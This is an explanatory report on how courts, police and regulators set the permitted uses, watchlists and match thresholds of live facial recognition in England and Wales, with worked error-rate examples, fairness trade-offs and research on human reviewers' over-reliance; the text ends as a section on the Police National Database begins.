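# How oversight bodies decide what AI systems may be used for and whom they may target

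## How limits on an AI system's use are set, and how its errors are counted

Organisations use AI systems to select people for actions such as a police stop, a benefits investigation, a medical prescription or an air strike. Before that happens, someone has to decide what the system is for, whom it may select, and how many wrong selections are acceptable in return for the right ones. That power may lie with a legislature, court, regulator, ministry, police leadership or city council. In this report, an oversight body is any institution that can allow, limit, review or stop a use. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system on people, and the supplier is the one that built it.

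On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that works to keep young Londoners away from violence, walked past a police camera near London Bridge. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, were using live face recognition, which scans passers-by in real time and compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software matched Thompson to his brother, whom a court wanted for breach of bail. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They ended the stop after checking the police record on his brother and seeing Thompson's passport photograph on his phone. Thompson later brought a legal challenge and lost. These facts come from the High Court's judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

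The stop depended on four decisions. The first was that police may scan a street to look for wanted people, which is the permitted use. The second was whose faces go on the watchlist, which defines the target population. That day the list included people with an outstanding warrant, and Thompson's brother was one of them. The third set the threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a preset number, which was 0.6 at the time. The fourth gave someone the power to change any of this afterwards.

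These decisions go wrong in different ways. Thompson's brother was correctly on the watchlist, so a tighter rule on who belongs there would have helped Thompson only if it had left his brother, a wanted man, off the list. A higher threshold might have helped him, but it would also have missed some people the police had good reason to look for. Neither change would settle whether the police should be scanning that street at all.

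### The instruments and how fast they change

Each decision is set out in an instrument, and the instruments differ mainly in who can change them and how long that takes. The times below are rough, and an emergency can shorten most of them.

| Instrument | Who controls it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A bill and votes, usually months or years, unless the statute lets a minister or agency amend parts of it |
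| Regulator's order | A regulator, within powers that a statute gives it | An investigation or consultation, then perhaps an appeal; weeks to many months |
| Agency policy | The deployer's own leadership | An internal decision, with or without consultation; days to months |
| Supplier's contract | Supplier and deployer jointly | Agreement on both sides, or the end of the contract term |
| Product setting | Whoever administers the software, starting from the supplier's default | Minutes of work once someone with authority approves it |

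A statute can leave almost everything to the levels below it. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes British police face recognition this way. General law on human rights and data protection still binds the forces, but the police write the rules specific to the technology themselves.

At the Metropolitan Police, the face recognition threshold changed faster than the policy, and the court took longer than either. The force decided on 14 March 2024 to review its policy, and the new one took effect six months later, on 11 September. The threshold had been 0.6, the default in NEC's software, since January 2020. It rose to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 on 25 July, while the old policy documents still applied. Thompson filed his claim in May 2024, and Holgate and Farbey ruled in April 2026, on a different policy from the one that governed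 his stop.

The drawback of speed is that whoever can tighten a setting in a fortnight can loosen it just as quickly. Changing a setting also attracts far less notice than a bill before parliament, although it may have more effect on how many people the police stop by mistake.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A system either flags a person or does not, and the person either has the property the system is meant to detect or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a flag on someone who has the property. A false positive (FP) is a flag on someone who does not, as happened to Thompson. A false negative (FN) is a person who has the property but whom the system did not flag, and a true negative (TN) is a person who does not have it and whom the system did not flag. The abbreviations also stand for the number of people in each category, and N is the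 total. The base rate, p, is the share of the population that has the property, (TP + FN) / N.

Most arguments about errors turn on which of these counts goes in the denominator:

- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the wrongly flagged as a share of everyone who should not be flagged.
- False discovery rate (FDR) = FP / (FP + TP), the wrongly flagged as a share of everyone flagged.
- False positive share = FP / N, the wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group.
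- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the missed as a share of everyone who should be flagged.

The false positive rate (FPR) is an innocent passer-by's risk of triggering a wrong alert, while the false discovery rate is the chance that an alert an officer has just received is wrong. The false positive share suits comparisons of how much mistakes affect whole neighbourhoods or ethnic groups. It equals FPR × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of the group that has the property the system is looking for. The share is therefore close to the false positive rate when the property is rare, and half of it when half the group has the property.

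### A hypothetical crowd of 100,000

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90% of those 20, it produces 18 true alerts and misses 2 people. If it also raises one false alert for every 6,000 of the other 99,980 people, it produces 99,980 / 6,000, or about 17, false alerts.

For the same day, the false positive rate is 0.017% and the false discovery rate is about 48%, so an officer who acts on an alert has nearly an even chance of approaching the wrong person. The two rates differ so much because the base rate is only 0.02%. About 5,000 people who are not on the list walk past for each person who is, so even a very low false positive rate produces almost as many false alerts as correct ones, despite the high detection rate.

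The table varies one choice at a time. All its figures are hypothetical, and fractions of a person are averages over many such days.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 17 | 2 | 48% |
| Stricter threshold: 80% detected, 1 false alert per 25,000 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| Rarer target: 2 people present, list of the same length | 1.8 | 17 | 0.2 | 90% |
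| Rarer target, list a tenth as long: 1 false alert per 60,000 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 48% |

The stricter threshold prevents about 13 wrong alerts but misses 2 more wanted people. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the wanted people have done and what a wrong stop is like, neither of which the software can determine. With the rarer target, nine in ten alerts are wrong, even though the software is the same. The system compares each face with every image on the list, so the number of false alerts is roughly proportional to the list's length. Narrowing the target population therefore reduces false alerts only if it also shortens the list.

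The starting figures are close to measured ones. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the police software on video from five live deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. Volunteers wearing barcoded badges walked through the crowd, staff scanned the badges at each pass, and the laboratory later replayed the video against a list of 178,000 faces. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a detection rate of 89% at a threshold of 0.6 and, for a list of 10,000 faces, about one false alert per 6,000 people. With one fixed set of face detection settings, detection fell from 85% at 0.6 to 82% at 0.62 and 79% at 0.64. False alerts fell to about one per 25,000 people at 0.62, and there were none at 0.64.

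The figures for false alerts are based on very few events. The "one in 6,000" figure comes from twelve false positives, from seven volunteers, in about 4,000 passes. Mansfield obtained it by scaling down from the longer list. The "one in 25,000" figure comes from two passes by a single volunteer. The test still needed volunteers, because in ordinary use a police force can count its wrong alerts fairly well but can't count its false negatives, since nobody knows which wanted people walked past without an alert.

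Error rates in actual deployments have been lower than in the worked example. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, the Metropolitan Police recorded one false alert per 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false, according to Holgate and Farbey. The share of false alerts was lower partly because the false positive rate was lower and partly because the base rate was higher. The two figures together imply about 140 true alerts per 100,000 faces, nearly eight times as many as in the worked example. The 2.1% figure therefore depends partly on where the police put their cameras, and the same software would have a higher false discovery rate on a street with fewer wanted people.

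Any one system involves some trade-off between false matches and missed matches, because the scores for true and false matches overlap. In searches with still images, Mansfield found that the highest score between two different people, excluding identical twins, was 0.653. Thirteen of roughly 4,000 searches gave the right person a lower score than that, so no threshold would have separated all the true matches from all the false ones.

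### Why two groups cannot have equal errors on every measure

The threshold can also affect who is falsely matched. At 0.56, the lowest setting in Mansfield's test, 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false match were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes. At 0.6 and above, the imbalance was not statistically significant, but at most seven people were falsely matched, too few to detect anything but a very large imbalance.

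A demand that a system make errors equally often in every group is ambiguous, as shown by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. Both were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, two groups cannot have equal false discovery rates, false positive rates and false negative rates all at once.

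The proof takes a few lines. Let the positive predictive value, PPV, be the share of flags that are right, so that PPV = 1 − FDR. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the property, and the system flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them; these are the true positives. Another (1 − p)N people lack the property, and the system flags FPR × (1 − p)N of them; these are the false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Put the two counts into that ratio, solve for FPR, and the result is

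FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If both groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of having the property, differs whenever p differs, so the false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people, and the share who should be flagged (the base rate) is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, half of its flags are correct (PPV = 50%) and it misses a fifth of the people it should flag (FNR = 20%). In A it flags 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so the false positive rate is 160/800, or 20%. In B it flags 80 correctly and 80 wrongly, so the rate is 80/900, or 8.9%. An innocent member of A is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent member of B. Cutting the wrong flags in A to 71 would lower its false positive rate to 8.9%, but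 then 31% of flags in A would be wrong, compared with 50% in B, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in the two groups.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With those base rates, if the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

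Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They required calibration within each group, meaning that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the property. They also required both groups to have the same average score x among people without the property, and the same average score y among people with it. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the property. Dividing by the size of the group gives p = (1 − p)x + py, where p is the group's base rate, and this rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups share x and y but differ in p, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. All the requirements can therefore be met only if prediction is perfect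 or the base rates are equal. The condition is slightly looser for yes-or-no flags, since a system that never flags a wrong person can have equal error rates in both groups even if it misses some people in each.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same constraint applies when people, rather than software, assign risk scores. Someone therefore has to choose which inequality to accept, as Amsterdam's officials had to for a welfare fraud model.

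The theorem rules out equality between groups on all the measures, but it sets no minimum for the error rates themselves. It does not show, as is sometimes thought, that every gain on one measure must worsen another. If better data raised PPV to 75% and cut FNR to 10% in both groups of the example, the false positive rate would fall from 20% to 7.5% in A and from 8.9% to 3.3% in B. Every error rate would improve in both groups, but the ratio between the two false positive rates would still be 2.25, because the odds p/(1 − p) would not have changed. Face recognition has made gains of this kind. An earlier version of the NEC software detected 72% of listed people with about one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, and the version that Mansfield tested did better on both measures with a longer list.

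### What human review does to the count

Most deployers have a person review an alert before anyone acts on it. Under the Metropolitan Police's current policy, trained officers compare the two images after an alert, and an alert alone is not sufficient ground for an arrest. Such a review changes the number of errors only when reviewers reject alerts. If they reject a share r of the wrong alerts and a share w of the right ones, FP × (1 − r) false positives and TP × (1 − w) true positives remain. In the hypothetical crowd, reviewers who rejected half the wrong alerts and a tenth of the right ones would leave about 16 true positives and 8 false positives. They could not recover the two people the system missed, because reviewers see only alerts.

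There are few figures for r from live policing. Holgate and Farbey report that the Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. The officers who stopped Thompson questioned him despite having doubts, which shows that doubt alone is not enough to prevent questioning.

Experiments suggest that r will be low. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated system's verdict and could answer again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own, because they overruled some correct verdicts and accepted some wrong ones. On pairs that the system got wrong,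 their accuracy was 31% to 45% lower than without the advice. Each participant saw only six such errors. The faces had also left the screen before the second answer, which made the task harder than it would be for an officer with both images in hand.

The way a system presents its result affects reviewers' judgments somewhat. In the experiments in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), people were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its verdict, but seeing only the verdict made them more inclined to declare a match. The amount of work required of reviewers also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected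 one missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68% against 66%). Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

It is less clear how far expertise protects against this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating. With the wrong advice, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced. Other results are milder. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis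 Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not, with weaker effects where experts did tasks from their own work. A deployer therefore cannot take r from the literature and has to measure it on its own reviewers.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires the people who oversee a system to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness is hard to inspect, but a deployer can measure the reviewers' rejection rate by slipping known mismatches into their queue and counting how many they reject.

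## Live facial recognition in England and Wales: who may be on a police watchlist

No statute deals specifically with live facial recognition, so the police in England and Wales rely on their general common-law duty to prevent and detect crime. A court accepted in 2019 that this duty gave them sufficient power. Garbett (2026) objects in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that Parliament has never specifically authorised the technology, a point the Metropolitan Police acknowledge. Garbett sits on the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor.

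It has therefore been up to police leaders to decide who belongs on a watchlist. Two court cases have tested how they decide, and the government now wants to put part of the decision into law.

### What happens at a deployment

In London, an officer who wants to use live facial recognition applies in writing to an authorising officer, giving the purpose and place. The application comes with assessments of the effect on the community, equality and data protection. Staff then build the watchlist from images the force already has, and the software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features.

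The camera covers a small area called the zone of recognition. Signs stand outside it, and the force normally announces the deployment beforehand. The software makes a template of each passing face and scores its similarity to every template on the watchlist. If no score passes the threshold, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once, and the operator sees only a blurred face. If a score passes, officers compare the two images and decide whether the match is plausible. Under the policy, they generally approach the person if the match is plausible, but an alert must not automatically lead to a stop.

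The force deletes the video within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours. Quick deletion protects the people on the list. But Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study the use of AI in policing, point out that it also means nobody can check afterwards how the police compiled a list, or which people on it walked past the cameras undetected.

The watchlists are long, averaging 15,537 names across the 130 London deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, according to an analysis by a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. The cameras scanned 1,707,194 faces in those deployments. Holgate and Farbey, drawing on this analysis, report that the average deployment identified 0.06% of its list, or about nine people, and that at least one identified nobody.

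### Bridges: the police must write down "who" and "where"

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the first major legal challenge to live facial recognition. He believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. The decisive issue was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". A published police policy can count as law for this purpose, but people must be able to foresee broadly when the police will use the power, and its use must not depend on the whim of an individual officer. More intrusive powers require more precise rules.

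The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, ruled for the police in 2019. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2020 because the force's documents did not define clearly enough who could be on a watchlist or where cameras could be used. The documents listed suspects, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people, categories the judges considered objective enough. But the documents also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover almost anyone in whom an officer took an interest. They gave no criteria for where the cameras could go. Data protection law did not supply the missing limits, since it required only that a deployment be necessary for law enforcement.

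Ball notes that the court also found the force had not done enough about possible racial and gender bias to meet the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

But Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on a passer-by who triggered no alert was negligible, and that it did not count for more because thousands of others experienced the same thing. Neither court thought the limits his lawyers had asked for were necessary. The lawyers wanted watchlists confined to serious criminals at large, cameras confined to places such as airports and large events, and police required to show a reasonable suspicion or real probability that someone they sought would be there.

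The judgment therefore required police forces to specify who could be on a watchlist and where live facial recognition could be used, but it let the forces decide both. A force could comply by clearly describing a broad watchlist.

### The Metropolitan Police policy of September 2024

The Metropolitan Police's current policy allows live facial recognition in only three "use cases". The table summarises the rules for each on where the police may use it and whom they may put on a watchlist.

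| Use case | Where | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| A: crime hotspot | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | People whom the local command suspects of the kinds of offence common there; suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; offenders under public protection supervision |
| A: missing-person hotspot | A small area where missing people are likely to be | All missing people the force is looking for |
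| B: protective security | Critical infrastructure, or a public event with intelligence of a likely threat, and the surroundings | Suspects in serious crimes or in offences that threaten public safety; people wanted by the courts; people with convictions or cautions under terrorism and national security laws; people under relevant orders |
| C: specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests that an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; supervised offenders; missing or vulnerable people; some victims of serious crime |

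Several of these people are not suspects. The police may look for a victim of serious crime to advance an investigation or keep the victim safe, and a past terrorism conviction is enough to put someone on a protective security list. The category "wanted by the courts" has no minimum level of seriousness. Eleven groups of offences can define a crime hotspot, including theft, criminal damage and immigration offences as well as terrorism and sexual offences.

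To find hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. Under the policy, an area is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area.

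Because of the "or", hotspots could cover anywhere from a quarter of London, if the same areas came top on both measures, to half, if no area came top on both. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the campaigners in the second court case, estimated 47%. The police put the figure at 25%, which fits the single score they say they give each hexagon. With access routes included, Utley's estimate rose to 85% of London, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The police replied that the parts of hotspots where they could place a camera made up 7.6% of London. That figure is lower partly because it excludes access routes and is a share of London's whole area, including private gardens and the Thames.

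Before approving a deployment, the authorising officer must consider, in order, whether it is likely to achieve one of the purposes in the policy, whether a less intrusive method would achieve that purpose, and whether the benefit strikes a fair balance with the effect on people's rights. If a less intrusive method would work, the officer must refuse. The officer must also give extra weight to privacy near places such as clinics, schools and places of worship, and consider whether cameras would deter people from a protest. A commander on the ground can stop the operation at any time. The police make all these decisions themselves, and no outside body has to approve a deployment or a watchlist.

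### Thompson and Carlo: a challenge to the policy on paper

In May 2024, Shaun Thompson filed a claim about the earlier policy, under which officers had stopped him. The police accepted that parts of the policy were unclear, replaced it and paid him a settlement. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the replacement. They argued that it repeated the fault found in *Bridges* because it still left officers free to put cameras in almost any busy place. They did not dispute that the police may use live facial recognition.

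The legal test was whether the scope of the power was in practice "dependent on the will of those who apply it". Holgate and Farbey held on 21 April 2026 that it was not, and dismissed the claim. They read the rules on why, who and where as conditions that must all be met, in addition to the proportionality assessment.

The campaigners objected that police may identify hotspots partly from "operational experience", which sounded to them like an officer's hunch. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied to a specific question about crime rates. They also refused to admit Utley's estimates, because the share of a city that a policy covers does not alone determine whether it is lawful, and because the claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter.

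A harder question was whether the people on a list must have a connection to the place. Thompson and Carlo's barrister said that nothing prevented the police from looking in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The policy requires a connection for many suspects, because the local command must want them for a type of offence common at the hotspot. The police's barrister conceded that it requires none for suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts or offenders under public protection supervision. The judges answered that if the police can find some people with a list, adding others does not intrude further on innocent passers-by.

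The camera scans every face whatever the watchlist contains, but each extra name slightly raises the chance of a false match for everyone who walks past. At the current threshold, the added risk to any one person is very small, and it falls on people the police are not looking for.

The campaigners also pointed out that watchlists used in different places were exactly the same size, which suggested that the police were reusing lists instead of building one for each deployment. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this, but they drew no legal conclusion because the claim was about the policy's wording, not whether the police follow it.

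### What the court did not decide

The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate or whether the police had met the equality duty. The judges said that discrimination could make a policy unlawful, but that the claimants' barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" that risk. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those recently installed in Croydon, south London, saying this would mean speculating about the future.

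Sir Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, called the result an important victory for public safety. Legal academics have read it more narrowly. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the way the claimants framed the case left significant questions unanswered. Oswald and colleagues list five, including how well the software works on different ethnic groups in real conditions, whether one large watchlist can suit many places, and who checks that officers still have reasonable suspicion when they arrest someone after an alert. They see a need for a regulator that can intervene in practice. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the judges' approach was defensible in strict public law terms but left campaigners with nowhere to take their wider concerns.

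These readings are compatible with the judgment. A court applying a foreseeability test can reject a watchlist category because it is vague, but not because it is too broad if it is clearly defined. Removing a clear but overly broad category would require a challenge on proportionality or discrimination. *Bridges* makes a proportionality challenge difficult for someone whom the cameras scanned without raising an alert. Someone whom officers stopped, as they did Thompson, would have a stronger case.

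Protests are the most likely subject for such a challenge. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the court that police should need a stronger justification to use the technology at protests, and Carlo said it had kept her away from a demonstration at the King's coronation. In mid-May 2026, a few weeks after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition while policing the far-right "Unite the Kingdom" rally in central London. Keenan thought the Court of Appeal might have to return to the subject, but the High Court's ruling stands unless it does.

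### Who can change a threshold

The policy's main conditions for a deployment cover purpose, watchlist, images, place, proportionality and publicity, but they don't set a minimum threshold for a match. The judges in the first *Bridges* ruling thought it neither necessary nor practical for the rules to fix the software's sensitivity, and the Court of Appeal's criticisms concerned other matters. The Metropolitan Police therefore made its own choice when it raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, and no law on facial recognition would prevent it from going back to 0.6.

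The equality duty indirectly restrains a force's choice of threshold. Mansfield's test found a significant racial imbalance in false matches at a threshold of 0.56, so a force that chose such a setting would have trouble defending it. But someone would first have to notice the change, and Oswald and colleagues ask who outside the police will check that thresholds remain suitable.

South Wales Police also use 0.64. Essex Police have used a setting of 55 with software from a different supplier. Comparing the two settings does not reveal which force accepts weaker matches, because each supplier's algorithm scores matches on its own scale, and neither setting is the probability that two faces belong to the same person. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same crowd with the same watchlist, and compare how many listed people each one found and how many others it flagged.

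Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition in March 2026, and by 10 May its officers were using it again in Brentwood. No statute specific to facial recognition set conditions for the restart.

### What the arrest figures show

London has by far the most data, though the published figures cover different periods.

| Period | London figures |
|---|---|
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 453 alerts, none of them false |
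| 11 September 2024 to 10 May 2025 | 1,707,194 faces scanned in 130 deployments |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 962 arrests; 10 people falsely flagged, none of them arrested |
| October 2025 to March 2026, fixed cameras in Croydon | 173 arrests |
| Two years to autumn 2026 | More than 3,000 arrests |

The 962 arrests and ten false alerts come from the force's annual report, as reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The two-year total also comes from the force and is quoted in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Together, the figures imply that arrests roughly doubled in the second year.

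Elsewhere, South Wales, Suffolk, Northumbria and other forces made perhaps a few dozen arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. That estimate is based on incomplete records, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central count of arrests or convictions resulting from the technology.

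In London, the cameras have found wanted people, some of them suspected of serious crimes. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) states that by October 2025 the police had made more than 1,400 arrests since they began using the technology, and that more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned.

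The number of arrests does not show how much the cameras helped, however. Officers might have found some of these people anyway by knocking on doors, and the count leaves out what else those officers could have done with their time. It also leaves out the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Overall crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% on the previous year while the fixed cameras were there, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to them.

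Counting only arrests and false alerts also leaves out people whom the system identified correctly but who had done nothing wrong. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements. The other 79 stops (92%) do not count as false alerts, because the software recognised the right person. Whether they count as successes depends on whether the purpose was to find people on the register or people breaking its rules. Supporters can reasonably argue that the checks deter offending, but the force would need to measure that separately.

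Of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, eight were Black. Ten is a small sample, and whether eight is disproportionate depends on how many of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If everyone were equally likely to be falsely flagged and three in ten passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 600 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the software is more likely to confuse two people of the same ethnicity. The police would have to publish the ethnicity of both passers-by and people on the watchlist before anyone could separate bias in the software from the effects of where police use the cameras and whom they list.

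### Legislating after the rollout

The government consulted on a legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) said a response was due within 12 weeks. The response came on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed.

The consultation received 13,845 submissions. Many respondents wanted the technology to be used only exceptionally, with a clear justification each time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, set out its position in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). It supported police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, and wanted data protection law to remain central. In a separate review, the ICO found that forces needed to check their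 systems better for accuracy and bias, and to make sure they were allowed to use the images in their databases. Using images without permission can affect a watchlist before it is deployed. Merseyside Police have avoided face recognition because they hold some 300,000 custody photographs that they should already have deleted.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a statute with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. A single new regulator would take over the work of several existing ones, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would also write a statutory code of practice and require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

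The plan requires police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", which is the closest it comes to a rule on watchlists. The Home Office says this means officers must believe that wanted people could be in the area. The wording resembles the reasonable suspicion test that Bridges's lawyers failed to obtain, but it is weaker. With 15,000 people on a list, an officer could believe that at least one of them might pass through almost any busy street. The requirement would restrict the police much more if they had to meet it for each category of person on the list, or for a minimum number of people.

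William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had seen police forces run deployments differently and hoped for consistent standards. But he also asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough money. Whether a safeguard is in the statute or the code affects how long it lasts, because a government can usually revise a code more easily than a statute.

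Civil society groups differ on the framework but agree that safeguards should have come before the wider use of facial recognition. Liberty, a human rights organisation that had long called for legislation, welcomed the government's commitment to it but said the safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached town centres. Big Brother Watch considers codes of practice inadequate because breaching them has few legal consequences, and it wants the government to halt the expansion until the safeguards exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, has concentrated on shops. In Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*, its associate director argues that the planned code for private companies must be binding.

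The government has continued to expand live facial recognition, paying £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces. The Metropolitan Police plan more fixed cameras in the West End. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports the technology and the planned safeguards, and thinks the consultation was needed to make live facial recognition acceptable to the public.

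The rules are to come in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November 2026. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is taking evidence until 3 February 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*. Police policy will therefore continue to govern watchlists well into 2027 at least, unless Parliament moves unusually fast.

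Scotland has chosen to settle the law before its police use live facial recognition. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* explains that most policing in Scotland is devolved and that the framework for England and Wales will not apply there. This approach delays any arrests the cameras would have led to, but it lets legislators decide without having to take equipment away from forces that already depend on it.

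### Extending the watchlist to immigration

While promising limits on police use, the Home Office was preparing to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", following trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead. It aims to spot people trying to re-enter the country unlawfully and to find people without permission to stay. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* cites reporting by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa or entered without leave, which the reports describe as civil rather than criminal matters.

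The Metropolitan Police can already list people suspected of immigration offences if such offences are common at a hotspot. The new plan would go further by letting police list people who are not suspected of any crime. The courts' reasoning so far probably would not prevent this. "People who have overstayed a visa" is a far clearer category than the one that failed in *Bridges*, so an opponent would probably have to argue that scanning crowds to find them is disproportionate.

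Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the BBC in the autumn of 2026 that she would not expect police to use live facial recognition to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. Under the government's consultation response, however, the seriousness of an offence is only one factor, to be weighed with the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. Home Office guidance for immigration officers requires watchlists to be proportionate and tied to a particular objective and place.

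It is also unclear who would oversee the plan. The Home Office names Webster as one of the outside overseers, but he told Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that immigration use was outside his remit. The proposed framework would cover public bodies other than the police, so the new regulator could oversee the plan if the Bill gives it the power.

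## The Police National Database: a match threshold raised and lowered again

Every police force in England and Wales also uses retrospective face recognition. Officers start with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, and search a collection of known faces for a match. The main collection is the Police National Database, an intelligence system that forces across the UK share. It holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and officers run some 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

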